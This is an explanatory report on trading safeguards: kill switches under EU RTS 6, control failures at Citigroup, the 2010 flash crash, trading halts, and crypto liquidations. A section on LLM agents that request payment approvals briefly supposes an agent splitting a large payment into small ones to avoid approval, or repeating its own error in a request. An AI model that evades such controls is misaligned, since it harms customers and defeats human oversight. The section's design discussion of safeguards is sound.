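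The staff who were supposed to monitor the trading did not stop it. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. When the market fell, its staff called other desks and read newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed about the problem at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

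### Warnings that staff had learned to ignore

Citigroup already had evidence that its warnings were weak. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the orders on. The warning was correct, because a software update had put price limits on trades that should not have had them, and nobody had told the desk. The trader explained that these pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Closing them was therefore usually right, which made a valid warning hard to recognise.

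Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. Even if every trader had acted sensibly, a record of overrides would have helped the firm find warnings that needed fixing. If staff dismiss a particular warning nearly every time, its threshold is probably too low or its data are faulty, and the firm can fix it before people stop reading the warnings.

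The PRA also found that traders could change a limit themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients, including 31 increases. The firm's rules required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the traders, like Goldman's employee, did not know the rules for the control they were using. Because they could raise the limit themselves, it did not reliably constrain them.

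### The legal duty to have a kill switch

A malfunction at Citigroup in May 2021 showed how many orders a faulty router can generate when staff are slow to stop it. Staff had switched off a check in the order router that they considered redundant, and because of a bug, this also disabled the check for duplicate orders. When a client later sent an order for one stock, the router began producing about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. An IT team at Citigroup sought approval from the trading desk and cancelled the parent order by hand by 2:45, when the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, about 650,000 of them would have been generated in the 18 minutes after the exchange noticed.

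EU law requires trading firms to be able to stop faster than that. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, a firm that uses trading algorithms must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from clients, on every exchange or other venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so that it can stop one source without stopping the rest. The UK has its own version of these rules.

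A trading firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately with a single decision. In its answer on *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, accepted a combination of switches and procedures in place of one physical button for all the firm's systems.

RTS 6 does not restrict the kill switch to one role, but Article 2 requires compliance staff at all times either to have direct access to it or to be able to reach someone who does. The firm also needs a written policy on using the switch and must test its emergency arrangements every year. As a backup, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request when the member is technically unable to do so.

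Cancelling waiting orders does not stop a faulty program from sending new ones. RTS 6 therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the program itself and a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system must disable it automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The rules for overriding a block are stricter. Article 15 lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it. A Mission Control employee acting alone could not have met these conditions, and lifting a block on the whole flow of orders goes beyond a specific trade. Article 11 deals with Goldman's other problem by requiring firms to tell traders, compliance staff and risk managers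 about changes to how their systems work.

How well firms comply is less clear. After the crash of May 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls, including their use of hard and soft blocks. Most firms had such controls, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA followed up with guidance in February 2026. It considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS.

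In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff poorly understood how the controls worked. Some firms did not name the approved operators in their lists of algorithms. The FCA required two of the firms to attest to their progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review relied mainly on firms' own assessments, supporting documents and meetings, and it reports no finding on kill switches. A firm that cannot say who operates an algorithm may still lose time in an emergency deciding who should stop it.

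### Stopping in the middle of a hedge

Some people in the industry opposed kill switches. Within months of the Goldman incident, Risk.net's *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported warnings that shutting down rogue algorithms could backfire. One concern is that many trades come in pairs. Suppose a firm takes on $58 million of share-price risk from a client and starts selling shares to offset it. If a kill switch stops the program after $20 million of sales, the firm still has $38 million of unhedged risk, and a 2 percent fall in the market would cost it $760,000.

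This is a good reason to plan the stop carefully. RTS 6 requires firms to have another way to manage their open positions and to be able to shut a program down without causing disorderly trading. The switch can apply to a single algorithm, so the firm can leave its other hedging programs running. A trader can also finish the hedge by hand.

The objection is a weaker argument against having a switch. The firm knows the size of the position when the program stops, and it can estimate the risk. If a faulty program keeps running, the position may keep growing, as the Citigroup trader's did. The objection is most serious for firms with large positions funded by borrowing, which may be unable to wait while staff work out what to do. It matters less for a customer whose LLM agent buys shares without borrowing, because after a stop the customer keeps the shares.

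### When an LLM agent asks for approval

Some LLM agents must ask a person before they make a payment or place an order. This approval request is closer to a soft warning than to a hard limit. The Citigroup basket was also held until someone responded, and one click released it.

A high approval rate does not show whether people are checking an agent's payment requests. If 1 in 100 requests is wrong, a careful user who rejects only the wrong ones still approves 99 percent, almost the same as the 100 percent approved by a user who never reads them. The useful measure is the share of wrong requests that people reject. A provider could estimate it by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong test request that its software would never carry out.

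The harm from a wrong approval also depends on the action. A programmer who approves a coding agent's bad edit can usually restore the earlier version, but a payment may be impossible to recover. Approval habits that are reasonable for edits can therefore lose a lot of money when applied to payments.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payment requests in a year, ten of them are wrong, and the user catches six. With a hard limit of $50 per payment, the four that get through cost at most $200. Without a limit, any one of them could empty the account. If the user becomes more careful and catches eight, fewer bad payments get through, but without a limit either of the remaining two could still empty the account.

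People would probably pay more attention to approval requests if there were fewer of them. The payment software could allow small payments to familiar recipients without approval, up to a daily total. It could require approval for larger payments and new recipients, and refuse anything above a higher limit. Without the daily total, an agent could split one large payment into many small ones that each need no approval. A button that approves everything for the rest of the session would defeat the purpose, much as "Override soft warnings" did.

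If the agent writes each request itself, the text may repeat the agent's own mistake, such as confusing shares with dollars. The software that sends the order should instead generate the request from the order and show the total cost. If it can't find a price, it should refuse the order. Citigroup's system replaced the missing price with −1, and the trader saw a reassuring number.

An approval should cover only the recipient, amount and price limit that the person saw, and it should expire after a short time. If the agent changes any of those terms, it should have to ask again. If nobody answers, the software should cancel the request. Goldman's employee took the absence of objections as support, but a customer may be silent only because they are asleep.

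Lifting a hard limit needs a separate procedure. RTS 6 requires a trading firm's risk department to verify the decision, but an ordinary customer has no such department and may know only what the agent has reported. The agent should not be able to ask for a higher limit in the same conversation where it explains why the payment is safe. Instead, the broker or bank could require the customer to raise the limit in its own app, with the change taking effect the next day. The delay would occasionally make customers miss a trade or pay a bill late, but it would give them time to find out what triggered the limit.

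## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was about 1,000 points, or 9 percent, below the previous day's close. The fall began in futures traded at CME. Two weeks later, CME's executive chairman told the Senate that the exchange had found no trades that appeared to be erroneous (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). The leading explanations of the crash describe a harmful interaction among programs that each worked as designed, rather than a faulty router like Knight's or a mistyped order like Citigroup's.

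### The afternoon, in Eastern Time

Share prices were already weak that day because of the Greek debt crisis. Prices were unusually volatile, and the order books held fewer waiting orders than normal. At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index.

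The standard account of what followed is the joint report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, released on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. The program was set to sell nine percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

At first there were enough buyers, including investors who wanted to hold the contracts and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades passed some of the selling pressure on to the stock market.

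The high-frequency traders soon held as many contracts as they were willing to. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active accounts of this kind never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, although they accounted for over a quarter of the day's volume. When the traders reached their limits, they sold again, partly to one another. The trades among themselves raised the volume without adding a lasting buyer, which the regulators' staff called a "hot potato" effect.

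The E-mini's price began to fall steeply at about 2:42. By 2:45:28, it was 5.1 percent lower than at 2:32, and the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than one percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment, CME's software paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and it rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

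Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15. Accenture, which had traded at about $40 at 2:46, traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Some prices jumped instead, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from small investors, including some whose stop orders had turned into market orders when few buyers were left. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. By 3:08, most prices were back near their earlier levels.

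### How a volume target can feed on itself

The program sold in proportion to volume, which makes sense in an ordinary market because heavy volume usually means plenty of buyers. On 6 May, its own sales added to the volume it was measuring. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the algorithm responded to rising volume by sending more sell orders.

A small model illustrates the feedback, though it is not an estimate of what happened that day. Suppose that *V* contracts a minute would trade without the program. Each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of total volume, counting the sale itself and any later trades as fast traders pass the contract on. The program's selling rate *s* then settles where

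*s* = 0.09(*V* + *m* × *s*), which gives *s* = 0.09*V* / (1 − 0.09*m*).

If *V* is 10,000 contracts a minute, the results are:

| *m* | Program's sales per minute | Total volume per minute | Share of volume that traces back to the program |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 989 | 10,989 | 9% |
| 5 | 1,636 | 18,182 | 45% |
| 10 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 11 | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 99% |

The selling rate grows without bound as *m* approaches 1/0.09, or about 11.1. Above that value, no steady rate exists, because each sale generates enough volume to trigger more than one further sale.

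The feedback also needs time to build, because the program bases its selling rate on the previous minute's volume. With *m* at 10, the rate after 13 minutes would be about 6,700 contracts a minute, still well short of 9,000. A value of *m* near 11 is also implausible. As the last column shows, it would mean that almost all trading was a reaction to one program, yet many others were selling that afternoon. Even with *m* at 5, though, the program sells 1.8 times as fast as it would if its sales created no volume.

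CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) reports that traders exchanged 73,880 E-minis between 2:30 and 2:35, and 276,094 between 2:45 and 2:50. The program's target of nine percent of volume therefore rose from about 1,300 contracts a minute to about 5,000. These figures cannot separate the volume that the program caused from the volume that other sellers brought, but they do indicate that the program followed its instructions closely. It sold its 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, and nine percent of all E-mini trading in that time was roughly 73,000.

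### What a price or time condition would have changed

In an earlier sale, the same seller had instead combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, according to a passage of the staff report quoted in the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The firm took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, or fewer than 250 a minute. At that pace, it would have sold about 3,400 contracts on 6 May before the pause, about a tenth of what it did sell.

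That difference matters because the intermediaries were willing to hold so few contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues put the combined holdings of the high-frequency traders and the slower market makers at no more than 6,000 contracts. They could have taken on 3,400 contracts from this seller even if no investor had bought any, but not 35,000. Other firms were selling too, so a slower program might not have prevented a fall, but it would have left more time for buyers to arrive.

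The E-mini stood at about 1,113 when the program started. With a price limit two percent lower, at about 1,091, the program would have stopped selling during the steepest part of the fall. On the prices that actually occurred, it could have started again soon afterwards, because the E-mini was back at 1,097 within about three minutes of the pause.

A firm that sells slowly stays exposed to the market for longer, and one that sets a minimum price may never finish its hedge if the price doesn't recover. But selling without either condition was expensive. Bart Zhou Yueshen, a finance researcher with access to the seller's trading records, estimated in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that poor prices cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the value of the sale.

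### The dispute over causes

The CFTC and SEC staff attributed the crash to an already unsettled market, one very large sale, and the way the seller carried it out. The seller, Waddell & Reed, disagreed in a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. It noted that its 75,000 contracts were only about one percent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and argued that the market normally absorbs sales of this size easily.

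The whole day's volume is a poor comparison for a sale that took 20 minutes, during which the firm accounted for about nine percent of trading. The timing of the sales is a better defence for the firm. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly seven minutes after it, so it sold about twice as fast while the price was rising as while it was falling. The program's selling cannot explain the crash unless something also happened to the buyers.

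Kirilenko and colleagues studied the buyers using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides, more than 15,000 in all. Among the accounts that traded often but held little, they labelled the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the others "Market Makers". They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price.

During the fall, this relationship stayed much the same for the high-frequency traders as on the three previous days, but it changed significantly for the market makers. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning that they accepted other traders' bids instead of waiting for buyers. The market makers held their purchases until after the pause.

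High-frequency traders can do harm in a crash without changing their usual behaviour. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34 percent of aggressive sales at the best bid, but 55 percent of the last 100 contracts sold before the bid dropped. They were good at taking the last available buyers just before the price moved. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), in a 2014 revision, concluded that this habit did not cause the crash but made it worse. On a calm day it speeds up small price changes in both directions, but in a one-way market it uses up scarce buyers.

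The staff report relied partly on a preliminary version of this research, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The trade records also left out orders that never traded, so they show what the fast traders bought and sold but not which bids those traders cancelled as the price fell.

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) examines the links between markets, using Waddell & Reed's own trades and order-book data sampled every 25 milliseconds. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) explains the mechanism. Normally, an arbitrageur buys from a large seller in one market and quickly resells in others, which connects the seller to buyers everywhere. When arbitrage breaks down, the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. At the widest gap, a trader could have bought E-minis for over one percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY.

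Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". They date the breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause but more than two minutes after the steep fall had begun. The breakdown therefore explains the last minute of the fall better than its start. It also helps explain why the seller got such poor prices for most of its contracts, which were sold after the breakdown.

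In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used the most detailed order data. It recorded every change to the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini order book, to the millisecond, and included Nasdaq's order book for SPY and SPY trades on other exchanges. Unlike Kirilenko and colleagues, they could see orders that did not trade, but the exchange's public data did not name the traders.

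They found the staff's explanation consistent with these data and thought it highly unlikely that spoofing by the London trader Navinder Sarao had caused the crash. They also compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when CME handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a similar path for much of the same hour but did not suddenly collapse, so heavy electronic traffic in a nervous market was evidently not enough to cause a crash.

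To explore what else a crash required, Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with two fast traders and a third participant representing all other traders. Whenever the price fell by at least two steps over two periods, a fast trader sold to every buyer at the best bid and then posted new quotes one step lower. They ran 100 simulations for each setting and counted a price move of more than five percent within about a minute as a crash. No simulations crashed when the third participant took 80 percent of the turns, 53 crashed when it took 50 percent, and 80 crashed when it took 10 percent.

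Adding selling pressure modelled on Waddell & Reed's raised these numbers to 2, 68 and 92. In the model, ordinary traders leaving mattered more than a large seller arriving. This partly follows from the design, because the researchers wrote a rule that made the fast traders chase the price. They present a possible mechanism and acknowledge that other models could produce the same pattern.

Much of this research is compatible. The sale accounts for a large part of the selling pressure, the fast traders' small holdings explain why they could not absorb it, and the breakdown of arbitrage explains why buyers elsewhere were little help. A single event cannot show which of these factors the crash could have happened without. According to IESE's *Market liquidity* (2026), the economists Xavier Vives and Giovanni Cespa hold that the crash had a more basic cause: the market lost its ability to absorb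 orders when traders most needed it.

### Did the five-second pause end the fall?

The pause came from Stop Logic, CME's safeguard against cascades of stop orders. It pauses trading when triggered stop orders would move the price beyond a set distance. For the E-mini, CME had set the distance at six index points, or about half a percent, and the pause at five seconds. During the pause, traders could cancel or change orders and enter new ones, except market orders. Trading then resumed with an auction, which set a single opening price from the accumulated orders.

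Duffy told the Senate, order by order, what triggered the pause. At 2:45:27 the E-mini was trading just under 1,070. Several sellers took it down to 1,062, where a stop order to sell 150 contracts became active. Those sales pushed the price to 1,060.25 and triggered more stop orders, which took it to 1,059. Another stop order for 150 contracts brought it down to 1,056, which would have triggered still more stop orders. The pause began because 1,056 was six points below 1,062.

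The main evidence that the pause helped is its timing. The E-mini was at 1,056, its low for the day, when the pause started. It reopened at 1,056.75 and gained about 40 points in three minutes. Duffy concluded that the pause had given buyers time to enter the market, as CME intended. CME Group had been more cautious four days after the crash, when it wrote only that the function had "arguably" worked very well.

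Duffy also pointed to the shares that kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. But the New York Stock Exchange had also slowed its trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture, at 2:45:52 and 2:46:10. Orders then went to other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers, and the prices fell further. The E-mini traded only at CME, so a pause there stopped all trading in it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for halts that cover every place a security trades, which US regulators later introduced for shares, than for Stop Logic in particular.

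Aldrich and colleagues doubted that the pause had caused the recovery. In their data, the market was still drifting down when E-mini trading resumed and turned upwards only about 15 seconds later. If CME's prices are right, the E-mini's fall was practically over when trading resumed, with at most three-quarters of a point left, so the disagreement is mostly about what started the recovery.

Aldrich and colleagues also found an anomaly in the price reports for SPY. From about 2:42:45, some reports of off-exchange trades arrived late, and the delay grew to 90 seconds. Until 2:46:18 nothing marked them as old, so a trading program could have read them as current prices. The reported price jumped back and forth between old and new levels, which could have led cautious traders to withdraw. The late reports paused shortly before the market turned. The researchers left open whether the delays helped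 cause the crash or resulted from the rapid trading, and whether CME's trading pause gave the late reporters time to catch up.

The pause may also have done harm. Before it, Nasdaq's order book for SPY responded to price changes in the E-mini within about eight milliseconds. Afterwards, Aldrich and colleagues detected no such response until about 2:55, and the gap between the two prices grew to five index points or more. Traders who had relied on the E-mini for the latest market-wide price had apparently stopped following it.

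The evidence is strong that Stop Logic interrupted that chain of stop orders, because the next ones could not trade during the five-second pause. The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is much weaker. Buyers may have needed the time to respond, or they may have come because the price was five percent lower than fifteen minutes earlier. The large seller was still in the market, so the recovery must have come from new buying or from other sellers holding back.

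### Every program within its limits

Few orders broke CME's limits. The exchange refused any single E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts, but an execution program sends many small orders. It also rejected sell orders priced more than 12 points below the last trade. This limit moved down with the price, so it could stop one badly priced order from causing a sudden drop, but not a long series of small declines. The market-wide trading halt for shares did not trigger because at that time of day it required a 20 percent fall in the Dow, which lost just under 10 percent.

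The traders' own limits could make matters worse. A fast trader who refuses to hold more than a few hundred contracts is managing risk sensibly, but when all of them reach their limits together, they all stop buying. Investors' stop orders also added selling as the price fell. Aldrich and colleagues suspected that arbitrageurs ran into position limits too. As the market fell, the arbitrageurs would have kept buying E-minis and selling SPY until they lacked the funds for larger positions, even though each new trade looked profitable.

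Stricter versions of the limits Knight lacked would not have solved this problem. Waddell & Reed intended to sell 75,000 contracts, so the order was within its authority. Its broker could have seen how fast the program was selling, but not how many contracts the high-frequency traders were holding.

The buy orders waiting in the order book would still have been a better signal for the program than trading volume. At 2:45:28, the program alone, selling 5,000 contracts a minute, would have used up the remaining buy orders in about 13 seconds, yet volume was near its highest level of the afternoon. If the program had also limited its sales to a fraction of the waiting buy orders, it would have slowed down as those orders disappeared. Such a rule also needs a price limit, because spoofers can fill the book with false buy orders.

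An LLM agent could make the same mistake by passing a customer's "sell everything today" straight to an execution program without a price limit. The software between the agent and the market should block such a sale until someone has set a minimum price.

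## Trading halts after 2010 and how they performed

When the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in some stocks during the 2010 flash crash, orders went to other exchanges. US regulators responded with pauses that apply to a stock everywhere it trades. The first version began in June 2010 and was replaced from April 2013 by Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps a stock's trades within a moving price band.

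### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The rule uses a reference price, the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, shares in large companies can trade up to 5 percent above or below it, and most other shares up to 10 percent. In an example from the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a large company's stock with a reference price of $25.00 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

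Suppose heavy selling brings the lowest offer down to $23.75, while the highest bid is $23.50. Nobody can trade at $23.50, because that price is outside the band. The stock enters a limit state, and for the next 15 seconds it can trade only at $23.75. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel, ordinary trading resumes. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause across all exchanges and off-exchange venues. The stock then reopens with an auction.

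Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a study by SEC staff, that the 2010 halt rule was triggered by trade prices, so one mistaken trade could stop a stock. The current rule is triggered by quotes and blocks the mistaken trade. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent in the flash crash. With a 5 percent band, it could not have traded much below $38 without a pause.

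Because the band follows a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, it stops sudden moves but not slow ones. In a steady decline, that average lags the market by about two and a half minutes, so a stock has to lose roughly 2 percent a minute to reach the edge of a 5 percent band. A stock that lost 1 percent a minute for half an hour would fall 26 percent without triggering a trading pause.

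Most limit states end within 15 seconds without a trading pause, as buyers arrive or sellers withdraw. The LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Roughly 65 percent of the pauses were in shares of smaller companies.

The evidence on the pauses is mixed. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return inside the old band after a pause, which suggests that many pauses began with a brief shortage of orders rather than real news. But prices might have returned without a pause. The study also used cancelled trades as a proxy for clearly erroneous ones, and found no fewer cancellations than under the 2010 version.

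### Halting the whole market

Limit Up-Limit Down pauses one security at a time. A market-wide halt, often called a circuit breaker, stops trading in all shares when an index falls too far below its previous close. Rises do not trigger it. Since 2013, the US thresholds have been lower than those in force during the flash crash and have been based on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. China briefly had a similar rule based on its CSI 300 index.

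| Rule | Measured against | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Up-Limit Down, large companies | Average of the last five minutes | 5% either way, for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause in one stock |
| US market-wide halt | Previous day's close | 7% fall, then 13% | 15-minute halt each time |
| US market-wide halt | Previous day's close | 20% fall | Market closes for the day |
| China, January 2016 | Previous day's close | 5% fall | 15-minute halt |
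| China, January 2016 | Previous day's close | 7% fall | Market closes for the day |

In the United States, the 7 and 13 percent halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day.

### 24 August 2015: paused on the way back up

On Monday 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, US share prices dropped sharply at the 9:30 opening. The S&P 500 fund SPY opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price. In a research note on that morning, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's. Those 327 products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80 percent of all exchange-traded products had none.

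There were many sellers and few waiting buyers. Early trading volume in these products was more than four times its usual level, while order books held less than a tenth of their usual orders near the best price, according to the summary of the SEC note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Gerig and Murphy (2016) compared 926 exchange-traded funds in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely as the quarter that lost the least.

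Late openings at the NYSE cannot fully explain why some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Some fund providers blamed the late openings, which left traders without current prices for many of those shares. But Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* points out that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also fell much further than its shares, all of which had opened on time.

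The pauses did not clearly help prices recover, and some probably delayed the recovery. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that about 60 percent of them began while prices were rising from their lows. SEC staff traced part of the problem to NYSE Arca, which listed many of the funds. Its reopening auctions could set a price only within a narrow range, so a fund that had fallen too far could not return to a sensible price in one step.

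Suppose a fund worth $50 falls to $40 and pauses, and the auction can raise the price by at most 5 percent. The fund reopens at $42. Price bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, at 10 percent, so the new upper limit is $46.20. Buyers quickly bid that much, but nobody will sell at that price, and after 15 seconds the fund pauses again. By the end of the second pause, the fund has been paused for a total of ten minutes, although buyers were ready to pay a fair price after the first.

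Customers with stop orders in the market did badly. InvestmentNews describes orders meant to sell after a 15 percent fall that sold at a 30 percent loss. NYSE Arca soon proposed wider limits for its reopening auctions (Federal Register, 2015). ICI, the US fund industry's association, argued that the exchanges also needed a common reopening procedure, which the rule had not required.

The market-wide halt did not trigger that morning because the index was out of date. The S&P 500 used prices from each company's main exchange, and by 9:35 trading had opened in only 38 percent of the index's NYSE-listed stocks. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. The published index therefore never fell more than 5.2 percent, while SPY, a fund that tracks it, was down 7.8 percent, past the 7 percent threshold. It is hard to say whether the missing halt did any harm, since SPY recovered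 in less time than the 15 minutes a halt would have lasted.

Wrong reference prices can also cause pauses. In June 2024, the data feed that US exchanges share sent out incorrect price bands, which needlessly halted trading in some NYSE stocks, according to the exchange's notices in Markets Media.

### China's four days with a market-wide halt

China's rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016, and the market reached both thresholds that day. The 5 percent threshold halted trading for 15 minutes. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the market reached the 7 percent threshold and closed for the day. On Thursday it reached both again in a session that lasted 30 minutes, including the halt, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

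Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how this can happen even when nobody panics. In the model, optimistic investors borrow money from pessimistic ones to buy extra shares, and both groups constantly adjust their holdings as prices change. If the market falls by 5 percent, it closes for the rest of the day.

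Without a halt, the share price *S* is an average of what each group thinks the shares are worth, weighted by wealth:

1/*S* = *w*/*S*ₒ + (1 − *w*)/*S*ₚ

Here *w* is the optimists' share of total wealth, *S*ₒ is what the price would be if everyone were an optimist, and *S*ₚ is what it would be if everyone were a pessimist. If the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth, *S*ₒ is $100 and *S*ₚ is $98, the price is $99.80.

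At the moment of closure, the optimists can no longer hold shares with borrowed money, because they could not sell if prices kept falling and might be unable to repay. They have to sell the extra shares to the pessimists, who will pay only $98. The price drops by 1.8 percent without any news. Optimists who expect the price to reach the threshold cut their borrowing earlier, which pushes the price towards it.

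The effect on volatility, the size of typical price swings, was much larger than the effect on the price level. In the model, daily volatility was about 3 percent in normal conditions, 6 percent near the threshold early in the day, and 4.5 percent near it later, when a closure would be shorter. Chen and colleagues also found that the effect is stronger when pessimists own less of the market, because the price before the closure is then higher and has further to fall. If each group owned half the wealth, that price would be $98.99 and would have only 1 percent to fall.

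The model leaves out most of the reasons for having halts, such as panic, missing information and faulty programs, so it measures their harm but not their full benefit. Its closure also lasts for the rest of the day, so it describes China's second threshold better than it describes a 15-minute pause. After the first halt in China, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In the United States, the second threshold is six points below the first and triggers only another 15-minute pause.

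Evidence from real markets is mixed. A 2024 version by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues adds tests on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, which Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market came closer to a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp drops became more likely. But falling markets are usually volatile anyway, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the approaching halt. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the opposite before most of the US halts of March 2020, with lower volume and steadier prices.

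Those four halts, during the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, are the only ones under the current US thresholds. None led to a 13 percent fall the same day, whereas both of China's halts ended in a closure. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, concluded that the US halts had relieved pressure on the market, though its members run the halts. Hui Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction beforehand and would probably have been fine without them. There is less disagreement about China's halts. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that they delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with news, and did not stabilise the market.

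Chen recommends setting thresholds according to how much a market normally moves. China's market was more volatile than that of the United States, but China set a tighter threshold, so ordinary bad days were enough to trigger it.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges operate around the clock and have no trading halt that applies to all of them. On the evening of Friday 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, bitcoin fell by more than 10 percent and many smaller tokens fell much further. Within a day, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money or small deposits.

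Exchanges automatically close leveraged positions before losses exceed the trader's deposit. A trader who deposits $10,000 to control $100,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10 percent, so the exchange sells the position shortly before that point. The sale lowers the price and can force the sale of the next trader's position, much as one stop order triggers another. If each 1 percent fall forces sales that lower the price by a further *k* percent, an initial fall of *d* percent grows to *d*/(1 − *k*). A 5 percent fall becomes 10 percent if *k* is 0.5 and 25 percent if *k* is 0.8, which might happen when market makers withdraw.

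The exchanges had other safeguards. Backpack Learn's *Circuit Breakers* lists the usual ones, including slower liquidations, price bands on individual exchanges, and insurance funds for losses larger than a trader's deposit. Another is the "mark price", a calculated price that exchanges use to decide when to close a position, so that one odd trade does not trigger a sale. This protection depends on the data used to calculate the price. The token USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own price, so some customers lost positions that a broader average would have protected. Binance later compensated them.

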